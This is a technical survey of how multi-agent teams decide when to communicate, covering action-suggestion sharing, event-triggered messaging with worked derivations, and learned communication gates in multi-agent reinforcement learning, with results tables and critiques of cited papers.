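The planner probably underestimates the gain from communicating, for two reasons. It counts what an agent gains from its teammates' observations but not what they gain from its own. It also assumes that the agents will soon see the full state, which understates the harm of staying silent.

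### Sharing a suggestion instead of an observation

If a friend suggests a restaurant without giving reasons, you can still infer that they think it is open. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2024) applies this kind of inference to teams of agents. At each step, every agent announces the joint action it would choose if it controlled the whole team and had only its own observations.

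The receiver keeps a set of beliefs that the sender might hold and removes any that would have led to a different suggestion. In the tiger problem, for example, an agent that suggests opening the right door must have heard the tiger more often on the left. The receiver combines the remaining beliefs with its own to estimate the joint belief and uses a policy planned for a team that shares everything.

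Asmar and Kochenderfer ran each test 2,000 times. The table shows average discounted reward when agents share all their observations, when they share only suggestions, and when one agent controls the team using only its own observations.

| Task (two agents) | All observations | Suggestions | One agent in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 59.5 | 58.5 | 34.3 |
| Box pushing, unreliable sensors | 204.3 | 199.8 | 178.8 |
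| Mars rovers, random start | 23.9 | 19.8 | 16.4 |
| Meeting on a 27-cell map | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The number of beliefs left after pruning is a poor guide to how much reward the team loses. In the box-pushing task, the set usually reached its limit of 200 beliefs, yet the team lost only 2% of its reward. In the Mars rover task, the largest set in a run averaged two beliefs, but the team lost 17%. Leftover beliefs do little harm if the same action is best under all of them, but even two can be enough to make the team choose the wrong action if their best actions differ.

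More precise messages can remove this ambiguity. When agents also indicated which part of their policy had produced a suggestion, the Mars rovers earned 23.9, the same as with full sharing. This requires the agents to have identical copies of each other's policies.

These agents send a message at every step without penalty, so the method changes only what they send. Suggestions aren't always shorter than observations. In the tiger problem, listening gives one of two observations, "left" or "right", while a suggestion can be any of three actions, opening either door or listening. Suggestions shorten messages more when agents have detailed observations and few possible actions. A team could combine suggestions with a rule for when to send them, but Asmar and Kochenderfer didn't test this.

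### Different beliefs, same action

Agents can coordinate with different beliefs as long as those beliefs lead them to the same joint action. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Shimron and Indelman, 2025) calculates how likely two agents are to choose the same joint action when each has observations it hasn't shared.

An agent first considers everything its teammate might have seen. For each possibility, it finds the joint action that would be best if they pooled their observations. It then selects the action most likely to be best, or communicates if that probability is below 1 − ε, where the designer chooses ε. Next, it repeats the calculation from the teammate's point of view for each possibility, to find the probability that the teammate will select the same action. Finally, it communicates if the unshared observations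 could change the action's expected result by more than a second threshold, δ.

Suppose two agents are looking for fires on a 2 by 2 grid, with sensors that are right 75% of the time. Both start in the top left cell, and each has privately observed that the top right cell is empty. After one observation, that cell still seems the most uncertain, so an agent using only its own data would go right. With both observations, the bottom left cell is more uncertain. The new method accounts for what the teammate may have seen, so both agents go down, as they would if they had shared all their observations.

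Shimron and Indelman also ran 75 trials on a 4 by 4 grid. The return measures how much uncertainty remains when the observations are pooled, and values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Inconsistent choices | Communication | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 0% | 100% | −7.44 |
| Never share | 50% | 0% | −7.57 |
| Earlier method, consistency only | 25% | 12.5% | −7.55 |
| New method, δ = 0.1 | 25% | 12.5% | −7.45 |
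| New method, δ = 0.05 | 25% | 62.5% | −7.42 |

The new method nearly matches full sharing with an eighth of the communication. But the methods' returns differ by at most 0.15, while the reported spread for each method is between 0.39 and 0.49, so the trials are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Lowering δ led to five times as much communication and barely changed the pooled return, though it left each agent better informed.

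The guarantee is also weak at these settings. With ε at 0.8, an agent can go ahead with an action that has only a 20% chance of being best. The agents still made inconsistent choices a quarter of the time. The method multiplies the probability that an action is best by the probability that the teammate will choose it, as if they were independent, but both depend on what the teammate has seen. If each probability is 70%, the product is 49%, while the true chance that both hold could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The guarantee is exact when both probabilities are 100%.

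A stricter threshold would require more communication, and checking it takes much more computation as unshared observations build up. Each agent has to consider every combination of what it and its teammate might have seen. If each has five unshared observations with two possible values, as in the tiger problem after five silent steps, there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations.

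## Sending when others' predictions have drifted too far

The number of joint beliefs an agent has to track grows quickly while its team is silent. If agents only need to follow a quantity that changes gradually, such as a position or a temperature, each can keep a single prediction instead. Agents predict a teammate's state from its last message, and the teammate runs the same prediction about itself. Since the teammate also knows its true state, it can calculate the others' error. It sends an update only when that error reaches a threshold, which control engineers call event-triggered communication.

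Suppose a robot reports that it is entering a corridor at 1 metre per second, and the threshold is half a metre. Ten seconds later, its teammates predict that it has travelled 10 metres. If it has actually travelled 9.7 metres, it stays silent. If it has slowed down and travelled only 9.5 metres, it sends its new position and speed.

*On LQG-Optimal Event-Based Sampling* (Thelander Andrén, 2020) traces the idea to Phillip Ellis of the Sperry Gyroscope Company, who suggested in 1959 that a system should transmit a new value only when the data had changed by a given amount. Chakravorty and Mahajan's sensor follows such a rule, waiting to send until the receiver's count is off by two or three. The usual alternative is to send at regular intervals, whether or not anything has changed.

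### A third of the error for the same number of messages

The gain over sending on a timer is easiest to calculate for Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. Over a time *t*, the state changes by an amount with mean zero and variance *t*, so the receiver's best prediction is the last value it received.

With a timer, the agent sends every *h* units of time. The expected squared error rises steadily from 0 just after a message to *h* just before the next one, so its average is *h*/2.

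With a threshold, the agent sends when the error reaches *D* or −*D*. The expected squared error still grows by one per unit of time until the agent sends, when the squared error is *D*². The mean time between messages is therefore *D*².

To find the average squared error, consider how often each error occurs over a long run. The error starts at zero after each message and wanders until it reaches an edge, which produces a steady flow of probability from the centre outwards. In a random walk, a steady flow goes with a density that falls in a straight line. The density is zero at the edges, because the agent sends a message there. The error *x* therefore has a triangular distribution with density (*D* − |*x*|)/*D*², and its mean square is

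2 ∫₀ᴰ *x*² (*D* − *x*)/*D*² d*x* = 2(*D*²/3 − *D*²/4) = *D*²/6.

A timer that sends at the same average rate has an interval of *h* = *D*² and a mean squared error of *D*²/2, three times that of the threshold rule. Its error is higher because it sends some messages when the error is still small and others too late. About 38% of its messages correct an error smaller than *D*/2, and about 5% arrive when the error is already more than 2*D*.

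Now suppose that each message costs *c*, and the team wants to minimise the squared error plus the message charges per unit of time.

| | Timer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time between messages | *h* | *D*² |
| Mean squared error | *h*/2 | *D*²/6 |
| Total cost per unit of time | *h*/2 + *c*/*h* | *D*²/6 + *c*/*D*² |
| Best setting | *h* = √(2*c*) | *D*² = √(6*c*) |
| Lowest total cost | √(2*c*) | √(2*c*/3) |
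| Lowest total cost if *c* = 6 | 3.46 | 2 |

Whatever a message costs, a team that replaces the best timer with the best threshold sends 42% fewer messages and has 42% less squared error. Under either rule, the combined cost of messages and error grows with the square root of the cost per message, so when messages cost four times as much, the total only doubles, provided the designer adjusts the timer or threshold. The threshold doesn't have to be exact, since a mean time between messages of twice or half the best value raises the total by only 25%.

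### Correcting the state instead of the prediction

Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, found the same factor of three for a controller. Random disturbances push a state away from zero, and when it reaches the threshold, the controller returns it to zero with an instantaneous push, called an impulse. The state behaves exactly like the prediction error in the calculation above, but the impulse changes the process itself, while a message to a remote observer corrects only what the observer believes.

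They also report a larger factor of 4.7 when comparing threshold-triggered impulses with a conventional timed controller, which applies a constant push between samples. When the timed controller uses impulses too, the factor falls to 3, so better timing accounts for only that part of the gain. The advantage over conventional timed control was greater for unstable systems, in which deviations grow by themselves, especially when samples were infrequent.

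The factor also depends on how many quantities an agent has to report. Thelander Andrén proves that it is at most 3 for random walks in several dimensions. If the walk is equally variable in *n* dimensions and the agent sends when its total distance from the prediction reaches *D*, the factor is 1 + 2/*n*. This gives 2 for a robot wandering on a floor and 1.67 for a drone in the air. With more dimensions, the distance depends less on chance and more on the time since the last message, so a timer does nearly as well as sending by distance.

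### When a threshold is the best possible rule

A threshold does better than a timer. *On minimum-variance event-triggered control* proves that, for the one-dimensional controlled random walk, no rule based on past and present information can do better than a threshold.

Lipsa and Martins (2009), in *Certifying the Optimality of a Distributed State Estimation System via Majorization Theory*, prove a similar result for a sender and a remote receiver. The state is a single number that follows

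*x*(*k* + 1) = *a* · *x*(*k*) + noise.

The noise is Gaussian, and both sides know *a* and the starting state. Each message carries a fixed penalty and arrives instantly and intact. The team minimises the expected squared error plus message penalties over a finite number of steps, with later steps counting for less. The best sender uses a threshold that is the same in both directions but may change from step to step. The best receiver multiplies its previous estimate by *a* when no message arrives.

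The proof is difficult because the sender's rule and the receiver's interpretation of silence depend on each other. With a symmetric threshold, the receiver can infer from silence that the error is small but not its direction, so the estimate does not change. In the two-site example, by contrast, silence raised B's confidence in one of the sites.

Later proofs relax many of these assumptions. Chakravorty and Mahajan allow other symmetric noise and tasks with no end, and they cover both a cost per message and a limit on the average number of messages. *State Estimation Over Delayed and Lossy Channels* (Soleymani, Baras and Johansson, 2023) allows several dimensions, noisy sensors, a fixed delay and lost messages. The sender in that paper transmits its best estimate of the state rather than its raw measurements.

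### Agreeing on a value and holding a formation

All these proofs involve one sender and one receiver. In a team, agents may have to agree on a value, such as a common speed, by repeatedly adjusting their own values towards their neighbours'. Formation keeping can work the same way. Suppose three drones should fly 5 metres apart in a line and are now at 2, 7 and 12 metres. If each subtracts its assigned offset of 0, 5 or 10 metres from its position, all three get 2, so they agree and the formation is correct.

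Agents can send fewer messages if each moves towards its neighbours' predicted values instead of their current ones. In *Event-Triggered Communication and Control of Networked Systems for Multi-Agent Consensus*, Nowzari, Garcia and Cortés (2017) explain that the hard part is finding a trigger that each agent can check alone but still ensures good performance for the whole team.

Nishida and Okano (2026), in *Distributed Event-Triggered Consensus Control*, derive such a trigger from a limit on performance loss. The team's cost combines disagreement with the energy the agents use to move. An agent sends when

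weighted squared prediction error > σ × estimated local cost.

When neighbours are far apart, the local cost is large and a small prediction error matters little, so the agent can stay silent. When they are near agreement, the same error could be most of the difference between them, so the agent sends sooner.

The designer sets a limit on how much worse the team may perform than one that communicates at every step, for example 10%. Nishida and Okano prove that for any limit above zero, there are settings that keep the team within it from any starting position. They assume instant communication, exact measurements and identical agents with known dynamics, and they demonstrate the method on eight simulated oscillators. The guarantee covers performance but not message savings, and their heuristic procedure for choosing the settings may not give the fewest messages.

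### A large team may do better with a timer

*Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system* (Meister, Aurzada and colleagues, 2023) shows that a threshold can lose its advantage over a timer in a large team. The agents start in agreement, then each follows an independent random walk. With a threshold, any agent that has drifted by *D* broadcasts its state, and the others immediately move to it. With a timer, an agent broadcasts at regular intervals, and the others respond in the same way.

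Meister and colleagues prove that, beyond some team size, the timer leaves less disagreement for the same average number of messages. In their simulations of teams of 2 to 80 agents, the crossover came between 30 and 55 agents. Changing *D* doesn't help, because it affects both schemes in the same proportion.

They leave the exact cause open, but their proof suggests an explanation. When one agent in a team of fifty reaches the threshold, the other 49 may not have drifted far. For them, the broadcast comes at a more or less arbitrary time, so the gaps between resets are irregular. Irregular gaps are worse than regular ones because the squared error accumulated over a gap grows with the square of its length. A gap of 1 followed by a gap of 3 accumulates 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 units per agent, while two gaps of 2 accumulate 4. The result depends on a single broadcast resetting the whole team, so it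 doesn't carry over directly to teams in which a message updates only the sender's state.

### Infinitely many messages in a finite time

A trigger can also require more messages than any radio could send. If the gaps between messages last 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, the agent would have to send infinitely many messages within 2 seconds. Engineers call this Zeno behaviour, after the philosopher's paradoxes about motion.

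If the permitted error shrinks with disagreement, an agent may have to send messages without pause. Suppose an agent is moving according to old information and passes exactly through the average of its neighbours' values. Its measured disagreement is then zero, so the permitted error is also zero. Since the agent is still moving, every message is out of date as soon as it is sent.

A practical trigger needs a fixed minimum gap between messages that is greater than zero. Ruling out Zeno behaviour doesn't guarantee one. If the gaps are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 seconds, and so on, their sum grows without limit, so there is no Zeno behaviour, but the gaps eventually become too short for any device.

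The simplest solution is to make the agent wait. In *Sporadic Control of Scalar Systems with Delay, Jitter and Measurement Noise*, Cervin and Johannesson (2008) studied a controller that had to wait at least one unit of time after each action. The state could drift past the threshold during the wait, but for a random walk the controller still had a lower total cost than a timed one. If it could check the state more often than it could act, the best threshold was above zero even with no penalty for acting, because acting on a tiny error would have left the controller unable to respond to a larger one during the wait.

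Some triggers guarantee a minimum time between messages without imposing a fixed wait. *Physics-Based Communication Compression via Lyapunov-Weighted Event-Triggered Control* (2025) proves this using the ratio of the error to the state, which is zero just after a message and can grow only at a limited rate. If the ratio grows by at most 0.5 per second and the agent never sends before it reaches 0.1, messages are at least 0.2 seconds apart. *Distributed Observers with Dynamic Event-Triggered Communication* (2026) proves the same kind of guarantee for agents that jointly estimate a system's state.

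This kind of argument can fail when disturbances are random, because a random walk has no maximum speed. With a fixed threshold, about 0.3% of the gaps between messages are less than a tenth of the average length, and there is no shortest possible gap. An agent in such conditions needs an enforced wait between messages or a clock that limits how often it checks.

### Lost and late messages

A threshold loses some of its advantage if messages go missing. Suppose the link loses each message with probability *p*, and the sender assumes that every message arrives. Each loss leaves a move of size *D* uncorrected until a later message gets through, which adds *p*/(1 − *p*) × *D*² to the mean squared error. The error rises by the same amount for a timer with the same message rate. The table shows the mean squared error as a multiple of *D*², with and without free, instant acknowledgements that let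 the sender retry at once. All cases use the same average number of messages, including retries.

| Messages lost | Timer | Threshold | Timer with retries | Threshold with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Without acknowledgements, the threshold's advantage over a timer falls from a factor of 3 to 1.8 when the link loses one message in five. Retries restore it to 3. But Meister and colleagues cite an analysis of separate control loops in which a timer did better than a threshold once losses passed a certain level.

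Soleymani and colleagues find that the receiver gains nothing from knowing whether a message was lost or never sent, as long as the sender gets acknowledgements. Under the best symmetric rule, the receiver keeps the same prediction in both cases. *Remote State Estimation over Unreliable Channels with Unreliable Feedback* (2025) considers acknowledgements that can also be lost, which leaves the sender unsure of what the receiver predicts. If channel quality varies, the sender may also benefit from waiting. *Jointly Optimal Policies for Remote Estimation of Autoregressive Markov Processes over Time-Correlated* (2025) proves that the sender should transmit only when its belief about the channel passes a threshold that depends on the current error.

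Delay also reduces the threshold's relative advantage over the timer. For a random walk, Cervin and Johannesson find that a constant delay increases the mean squared error by an amount equal to the delay, whatever the rule for sending. With an average of one message per unit of time and a delay of 0.5, the threshold's error rises from 0.17 to 0.67 and the timer's from 0.5 to 1, so the timer's error falls from 3 times the threshold's to 1.5 times.

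### Poor models

An inaccurate prediction model mostly leads to extra messages. Suppose a robot drives at a steady 1 metre per second, but everyone's model, including its own, predicts 0.9. With a threshold of 1 metre, the robot has to send an update every 10 seconds even though nothing unexpected has happened. These updates still keep its teammates' estimate of its position within 1 metre of the truth.

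A mismatch between copies of the model is more dangerous. If the robot's own copy correctly predicts 1 metre per second while its teammates' copies predict 0.9, the robot sees no error and stays silent. After a minute, its teammates' estimates of its position are off by 6 metres. Nishida and Okano avoid this by having every copy start from the same transmitted state and follow the same equations.

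Agents also don't always need a model of each other's movement. *Distributed Robust Model Predictive Control for Optimal Consensus of Unknown Multiagent Systems* (2026) addresses teams whose dynamics are unknown. While the agents compute a plan together, each agent's neighbours all hold the same value that it broadcast, and the trigger keeps the difference between that value and the agent's true current value below a threshold.

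### Errors that make no difference to the task

Even with a perfect model and link, a message may not be worth sending, because the prediction error it corrects may not affect the task. Suppose a follower needs to know a leader's position only to within 1 metre, and the leader moves as a random walk. The mean time between messages grows with the square of the error threshold, so lowering the threshold from 1 metre to 0.5 metres quadruples the number of messages without helping the team.

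The direction of an error can matter more than its size. Suppose a cart is 2 metres to the right of its target, but a remote controller estimates that it is 3 metres away. The controller pushes the cart left harder than it should, which still moves the cart towards the target. If the estimate is 1 metre, the controller pushes too weakly and the cart returns more slowly, even though the error is again 1 metre. The trigger in *Physics-Based Communication Compression via Lyapunov-Weighted Event-Triggered Control* accounts for this by weighting an error by its effect on stability.

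How much an error matters can also depend on where it occurs. Melo and colleagues' robots needed to know each other's positions only near a doorway. A single threshold tight enough for the doorway would make such robots send needless updates everywhere else. A threshold that depends on location avoids this, but the designer then has to know where errors matter or let the agents learn that from the task reward.

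## Policies learned by trial and error

If designers can't write down a model of a task or say where errors matter, they can let agents learn from the task reward. In reinforcement learning, agents start by acting more or less at random, attempt the task many thousands of times, usually in simulation, and gradually favour the choices that led to high rewards. Each agent's policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its internal settings.

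### Training together, acting apart

At each step, the network combines the agent's observation with its memory of earlier steps and any messages from teammates. It then produces an action and a message, and a part of the network called a gate decides whether to send the message. The messages are usually lists of a few dozen numbers that mean nothing at first, so the agents have to develop a code while they learn the task.

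Agents usually train together but act separately. During training, a second network called a critic receives every agent's observations and estimates the team's expected reward. Agents become more likely to repeat choices that earn more than this estimate. After training, the designers discard the critic, and each agent relies on its own observations and the messages it receives.

Designers can discourage unnecessary messages by subtracting a penalty λ from the training reward each time an agent sends a message. This penalty is the message price from earlier sections. Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) trained gates this way in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

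Gates are hard to train because they make a yes-or-no choice. Neural networks normally learn by calculating how a small change in each setting would affect the result, but a small change usually doesn't change a gate's choice. Vijay and colleagues tried two solutions. With REINFORCE, the agent treats sending a message as another action, tries it at random, and becomes more likely to repeat it after good results. Gumbel-Softmax replaces the yes-or-no choice with a smooth approximation during training.

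REINFORCE learns slowly because a message affects the reward only later, through another agent's actions, and everything else the team does affects the reward too. Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 10 between attempts, and a message raises the average reward by 0.5. The team would need about 3,200 attempts with the message and 3,200 without it for this gain to be twice its standard error.

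### How a gate can close for good

Senders and receivers also depend on each other to learn. Suppose the two robots from the two-site example have to learn the selective plan. A's only possible message is a warning that the load is at the unusual site. Let *q* be the probability that A sends the warning when it is true, and *r* the probability that B acts on it. The team's average net reward is

9 + 0.1 · *q* · (10*r* − *c*).

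Sending more often raises the reward only if *r* is greater than *c*/10, so when *c* is 4, B must already act on more than 40% of warnings. But B can learn to do this only in rounds when A sends a warning.

Suppose training starts from *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1 and changes each probability in proportion to how much an increase would raise the reward. If each message carries a penalty of 4, subtracted from the reward, *q* dips to 0.4 while B learns, and then both climb to 1. If the penalty is above 6, A stops sending before B has learned enough. B then has nothing to learn from and A has no reason to try again, so the team stays silent, even though the selective plan is worth using at any penalty below 10. If B had acted on every warning from the start, A would have learned to send at any penalty below 10.

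Vijay and colleagues saw this failure in practice, as agents stopped communicating before their messages meant anything. To fix this, they applied the penalty in only half of the training episodes and told the agents which episodes those were. The agents could then keep their gates open and learn to use messages in the episodes without the penalty.

In *Event-Triggered Communication Network with Limited-Bandwidth Constraint for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) instead trained the agents with every message sent, then trained only the gate. Vijay and colleagues object that the messages then can't adapt to being sent less often.

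Penalties for things other than messages can go wrong in the same way. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, penalised teams in the video game StarCraft for losing units. When the penalty had the same weight as the reward, the win rate rose from 63% to 97%. At five times that weight, the agents learned to avoid combat and won no games.

### Capping the message rate

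Designers often don't know which penalty will produce the message rate they want, so some cap the rate instead. Hu and colleagues use the channel's bandwidth to calculate how often each agent may send. If every agent messages every other agent separately, 20 links share the channel in a team of five and 90 in a team of ten, so each agent in the larger team may send only 22% as often.

Training then finds the penalty by repeatedly applying

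λ ← max(0, λ + η · (messages sent − messages allowed)),

where η is a small step size. The penalty rises while the team sends too much and falls while it sends too little. If this process settles, the team's average message rate is within the cap.

*Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* describes a similar method for strict budgets, but mainly uses a softer one. Agents are penalized only when they exceed the budget, by 0.01 times the square of the excess. The penalty for a small excess is tiny, so a team will usually exceed its budget. For example, if each extra unit of communication is worth 0.1, the team does best by going 5 units over.

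### From constant broadcasting to selective messages

Between 2016 and 2021, researchers developed ways for agents to learn when to send, whom to listen to and how much to say. In Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus's CommNet (2016), every agent broadcast its internal state at every step, with no gate to control when it sent, and received the average of its teammates' states. This made training easier because the whole process was differentiable, but averaging dilutes important messages. In a team of ten, if only one agent has seen the target, its report makes up a ninth of what each teammate receives.

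In *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) added a gate to this design and called the result IC3Net. They tested it on predators searching a grid for prey. Competing predators learned to communicate while searching and stop once they had reached the prey. Cooperating predators had little reason to stay silent, since sending messages carried no penalty, and they kept their gates open almost all the time. Singh and colleagues suggest fixing the gate open for such teams.

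*Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2019) considers a shared radio channel on which only *k* agents can broadcast at each step. In its system, SchedNet, each agent gives its own observation a weight, and the agents with the *k* highest weights broadcast. SchedNet performed 32% to 43% better than alternatives such as staying silent or taking turns. However, it does not reduce the number of messages, because it fills all *k* slots even if no agent has anything useful to report.

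Other designs reduced how often agents send messages. Zhang, Zhang and Lin (2019), in *Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Variance Based Control*, limited how much messages could vary during training, to remove noise but keep the useful content. Their agents used 2 to 10 times less communication than other leading methods in StarCraft II. Like a threshold trigger, Hu and colleagues' gate, ETCNet, compares an agent's current message with the last one it sent, but it learns which changes are worth reporting. Receivers keep using the last message until a new one arrives. In many earlier systems, a silent agent's message became a list of zeros, so its teammates lost information they had already received.

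TarMAC (2019) lets receivers choose which messages to focus on. Each message comes with a short label, which the receiver compares with a description of what it needs. If three messages have matching scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets 79% of the receiver's attention and the others get about 11% each. Every agent still sends to everyone, so this doesn't save any messages. I2C (2020) reduces the number of messages by having agents request information only from selected teammates. But as Vijay and colleagues point out, the request and reply must both arrive before the agent acts, which requires a fast connection.

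Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*, reduced the size of messages with a method called an information bottleneck. It encourages agents to keep only useful information, so their messages are more predictable and take fewer bits to encode. In the two-site example, if A always reports the location, each report carries only 0.47 bits of information on average because the load is usually in the same place.

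Shortening an agent's messages can leave it with less information for its own decisions, because in many systems the agent uses the same internal summary to choose actions and to write messages. In *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026) separate communication from action selection and report only a slight loss of performance as bandwidth shrinks.

### How many messages a penalty can save

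Vijay and colleagues tested their penalty on five agents that had 20 steps to use a secret known to only one of them. A single broadcast would have been enough, which is four messages if each recipient counts separately. Without a gate, the agent with the secret sent 76 messages, and so did each teammate, despite having nothing to report. With IC3Net's gate, which has no penalty, the agent with the secret sent 64 and each teammate sent 46. With a penalised gate, they sent 6.5 and 0. The teammates' average reward fell only from 17.9 out of 20 without a gate to 17.1 with the penalised one.

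In a harder task, ten agents searched a grid for a target. They succeeded 14% of the time without messages and 81% of the time with 711 messages per episode. With a small penalty on messages, the best team sent 182 and succeeded 83% of the time. With larger penalties, some teams sent only three to six messages and succeeded 31% to 37% of the time.

### Failing to find a code

Teams can fail to learn to communicate even without a penalty for sending messages. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, compared learned messages with scripted ones of the same size. In their tasks, one agent sees which of four options is correct, and the other has to act on that information. Each message has two bits, just enough to identify one of the four options. The table shows success rates over 25 training runs.

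| Task | Silence | Learned messages | Scripted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aircraft guides a ground vehicle | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Two arms move a bar that one can't see | 49% | 56% | 94% |
| Two humanoids carry an object by fixed handles | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The humanoids don't need messages because each can feel the other's movements through the object. In the two-arm task, learned messages did not do significantly better than silence, even though scripted messages show that two bits are enough. RIAL, an older learning method, reached 69%.

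To find out what went wrong, Chauhan and Bera started some runs with networks that had trained with the scripted sender. The receiver already acted on messages, but the sender had to learn what to say. Success rose from 56% to 86%. The receiver's use of messages may not explain the whole increase, since these networks had also learned to move the arms and had twice as much training in total. But the result does show that reinforcement learning can find a working two-bit code and keep using it. Similarly, when robot B already acted on messages, robot A's gate opened at every price at which they were worth sending.

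The arms may also have had less incentive to develop a code, because they succeeded about half the time without communicating. A receiver could therefore do fairly well while ignoring messages it didn't understand, but the ground vehicle couldn't succeed that way.

A code that works within one team may be useless to agents from another. In the vehicle task, agents trained together succeeded 98% of the time, but pairs of agents from different training runs succeeded only 14% of the time. A designer therefore can't replace one member of a team with an agent from another team without retraining.

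### Sending when beliefs disagree

*When to Communicate* (Kaman, 2026) replaces IC3Net's trained gate with a fixed rule. Each agent's network produces a belief, a set of probabilities over eight categories. One agent sends a message to another if the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their beliefs, a measure of how different the two distributions are, was above a threshold ε at the previous step.

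Kaman tested the rule on predators that search for prey and each receive their own reward. The table shows averages over five training runs. An episode ends when every predator has reached the prey, or after 40 steps on the smaller grid and 80 on the larger one.

| Grid | Gate | Steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | IC3Net | 27.2 | 89% |
| 10 by 10 | Belief rule, ε = 0.3 | 27.3 | 85% |
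| 10 by 10 | Belief rule, ε = 0.5 | 28.1 | 87% |
| 20 by 20 | IC3Net | 75.3 | 31% |
| 20 by 20 | Belief rule, ε = 0.1 | 75.5 | 28% |
| 20 by 20 | Belief rule, ε = 0.5 | 73.8 | 42% |
| 20 by 20 | Belief rule, ε = 1.0 | 75.6 | 35% |

The belief rule is slightly worse on the small grid but better on the large one if the threshold is right. The 11-point gain on the large grid is about 2.5 times its standard error, but it comes from the best of four thresholds Kaman tried, which makes the evidence weaker. Kaman also couldn't reproduce IC3Net's original result of 52.4 steps on this grid, so the rule may have beaten a poorly trained version of IC3Net.

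The larger problem is that agents must communicate their beliefs to each other before they can apply the rule. A threshold trigger avoids this because the sender can work out what its teammates predict from its own past messages. Kaman's agents would have to exchange eight numbers at every step to decide whether to send a full message of 128. At the best threshold, they sent full messages about 38% of the time, so they would exchange about 57 numbers per step on average instead of 128. This saves bandwidth but doesn't help if each transmission has a fixed cost, because the agents still transmit at every step.

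The results also do not show that the belief rule uses messages efficiently. The reward did not penalize sending messages, and IC3Net sent the fewest throughout training, so the belief rule's higher success on the large grid came with more communication.

KL divergence also depends on the order of the two beliefs. Suppose one agent gives two possibilities 90% and 10%, while its teammate gives them 50% each. The divergence is 0.37 from the first agent to the second and 0.51 from the second to the first. With a threshold of 0.5, the uncertain agent would send a message and the better-informed one would stay silent.

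### Learning from mistakes in hindsight

Another approach is to find the moments when agents needed help and train the gate to recognise them. *Early to Share, Late to Save* (Gupta, Yakolli and Gautam, 2026) tested this with two simulated agents following written directions through a building. One walked the whole route, the other started halfway along it, and each could send three messages.

Gupta and colleagues first had the agents travel without communicating, and marked every step at which one agent chose the wrong move while its partner chose the right one. They then trained a gate to predict these steps from the agent's memory and the number of messages it had left. This is ordinary classification with known answers, so it avoids the noise of REINFORCE.

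However, the gate controls when an agent sends a message, and its training labels mark when that same agent could have used help. The method as described therefore trains an agent to send when it is likely to be wrong and its partner is likely to be right.

The trained gate sent most of its messages in the first three steps. Gupta and colleagues argue that early messages make the agents' memories lastingly more alike. The trained gate raised their similarity score by 0.072, compared with 0.020 for sending at random and 0.017 for sending when most uncertain. But sending at every step until the three messages ran out raised it by 0.078, so the trained gate wasn't needed for this gain.

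Messages barely helped the agents find their way. In unfamiliar buildings, the agent walking the full route succeeded 8.7% of the time without messages and 8.9% with either three messages or an unlimited number. An agent trained alone did better, at 9.2%, although the paper describes 8.9% as an improvement on this. Because even unlimited messages made almost no difference, the test can't show whether the gate sends messages at good times.

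### Training messages to improve decisions

An agent can also learn what to say by estimating how much a message would help its receiver. In *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (Amoh, Parker and Marrero, 2026), a critic estimates the value of the receiver's best action with and without the message. Training favours messages that increase this value. Agents whose information would help the team most go first, and the others take their messages into account before acting.

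This measure can undervalue bad news. Suppose B expects to earn 9 by going to the usual site, but A knows that the load has gone and that another job is worth 2. If A tells B, the estimated value of B's best action falls from 9 to 2, so the message scores −7 even though it raises B's actual reward from 0 to 2. If the critic is accurate, such errors cancel out on average over all the messages A might send, but the score for any one message can be misleading.

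The critic may also learn to ignore messages, in which case every message scores zero and the sender learns nothing. Amoh and colleagues prevent this by penalising the critic if its estimates with and without a message are too similar. The penalty keeps the sender learning, but it also pushes the critic to give different estimates even when a message is irrelevant.

On four StarCraft maps, the method won 59% to 78% of battles, 13 to 15 percentage points more than an earlier method that also sent messages in sequence. Removing the training for useful messages lowered the win rate by 12% on one map, and removing the sequence lowered it by 9.1%. These results suggest that both parts help, but they don't show how to send fewer messages, because the method doesn't penalize sending and every agent writes a message at every step.

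### Taking messages away after training

Researchers can test whether a trained team needs its messages by removing them and measuring how much performance drops. Shmueli and Shperberg did this with simulated robots whose joints were divided between two or four agents. The agents learned a simulator of their task and practised in it with messages. In one set of runs they also used messages when controlling the robot outside this learned simulator, and in another they didn't. The table shows the average and standard deviation of the reward across three runs.

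| Robot | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, two agents | 2,527 ± 229 | 982 ± 1,303 |
| Ant, two agents | 1,836 ± 678 | 1,491 ± 80 |
| Ant, four agents | 1,574 ± 304 | 1,657 ± 162 |

Removing messages seems to have hurt HalfCheetah badly, but the evidence is weak because there were only three runs without messages and their results varied widely. The four-agent Ant lost nothing, and the two-agent Ant lost 19%, which is well within the variation between runs.

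The HalfCheetah agents share one rigid body, like Chauhan and Bera's humanoids, which did just as well without messages. But the humanoids tested without messages had also trained without them, whereas the HalfCheetah agents had trained with them. The HalfCheetah agents may therefore have lost reward because their policy relied on a missing input, even if the task doesn't require messages. To find out, researchers would also have to train a HalfCheetah team that never communicates.

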